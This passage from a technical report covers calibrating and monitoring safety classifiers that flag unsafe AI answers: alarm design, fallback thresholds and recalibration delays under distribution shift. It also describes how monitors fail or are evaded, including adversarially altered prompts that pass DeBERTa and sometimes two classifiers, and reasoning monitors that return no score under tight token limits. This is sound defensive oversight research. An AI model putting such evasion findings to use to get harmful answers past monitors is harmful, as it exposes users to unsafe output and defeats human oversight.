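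5. *Fallback.* After a risk alarm, the service switches to a stricter threshold until recalibration is complete. This threshold catches 97% of unsafe answers but flags 15% of harmless ones instead of 3%.
6. *Changes to the system.* Any new model or safety policy requires a new calibration before launch.

Suppose a new kind of request replaces a quarter of the unsafe traffic, and the monitor misses 34% of the resulting answers. The overall miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, so 100 harmful answers a day get through instead of 20. With the best stake, the betting test needs on average at least 145 unsafe cases to detect this. The next table, also illustrative, shows how the delay depends on the response.

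| Response | Days until the threshold first changes | Harmful answers let through by then |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recalibration only, with the shift just after a round | 32 | 3,200 |
| Risk alarm with 1,000 labels a day | 16.5 | 1,650 |
| Input alarm after one day, then 4,000 labels a day until the risk alarm | 6.4 | 640 |
| Input alarm after one day, with an immediate switch to the fallback | 1 | 100 |

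The input alarm may well not go off. The new kind makes up only 250 of 100,000 answers, so it can change the KS distance by at most 0.0025. Normal day-to-day variation would probably hide a change that small, unless harmless traffic also changed noticeably at the same time. The second row is therefore more realistic for a shift limited to unsafe requests.

After switching to the fallback, the operator needs 300 new unsafe cases. Collecting them takes 7.5 days at 4,000 labels a day, and the last labels arrive two days later. During those 9.5 days, another 285 harmful answers get through, and the monitor flags about 12,000 more harmless answers a day than before. The operator should not reuse the cases that set off the alarm, because they are not an ordinary sample.

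These delays can be much longer when the betting test has already been running for weeks. The fallback's 97% detection rate is also uncertain, since nobody has yet labelled the new kind of request. Without new labels, flagging everything is the only way to be certain of meeting the limit. If the shift begins in the middle of a month, the next scheduled sample contains both old and new traffic, so the threshold set from it may again be too lax.

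Switching to the fallback at the first input alarm lets through the fewest harmful answers, but each false alarm would cause about 113,000 unnecessary flags over 9.5 days. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the harm is severe, but it makes the choice of detector more important. In Leong's tests, a scan martingale detector raised false alarms on at most 1% of unshifted streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS detector.

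### Changes that need a new calibration

Before a new model launches, the operator can run it on recent queries without showing users the answers, then label those answers and calibrate on them. The old model can stay in service until a threshold for the new model passes calibration. After a policy change, reviewers can relabel stored answers under the new rules. In either case, the operator should restart the alarms with new reference data.

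A less obvious change, such as a shift to longer conversations, could also alter the error rates. Schirmer and colleagues note that a classifier's scores may depend on how far an answer or conversation has progressed, but they use a single threshold throughout.

A change of settings can disable a monitor completely. Leong limited three reasoning models used as monitors to 16 tokens per reply. Each model used all its tokens on hidden reasoning and produced no valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would hide this failure. The operator should count missing scores and treat them as monitor failures.

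### A simple threshold or more adaptation

A fixed threshold with a continuous random audit is a sensible starting point, because most other methods also need the audit. The audit provides labels for the risk alarm, for correcting a judge's bias and for checking whether reweighting has worked. In the illustration, adding a risk alarm halved the number of harmful answers let through without extra routine labelling. More complex methods can add little, as Opoku and Banahene found with similarity weights.

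Adaptation is more useful when its requirements clearly hold. Reweighting suits regular changes between known categories, such as weekdays and weekends. Online updates suit tasks where the outcome of nearly every case is soon available. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a related method, conformal decision theory, which also controls long-run risk without assumptions about the distribution.

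Deliberate attacks may change too quickly for a random audit to catch. A second classifier can help direct extra reviews to suspicious cases. Leong took 49 harmful prompts that an attack had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe, and Llama Guard still flagged 37 of them. In another test, the attacker had full access to two closely related models and targeted both, and 11 of 20 prompts ended with scores below 0.5 on both. The operator should not add labels from these extra reviews to the calibration set without weighting them.

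Recalibrating more often does not by itself shorten the delay. The hypothetical service finds about 70 unsafe answers a week, but a weekly round with a 5% limit needs at least 136. The operator would have to reuse older cases, which may no longer resemble current traffic, or label roughly twice as many answers. Even with 136 cases, the round would succeed only if some usable threshold missed none of them.
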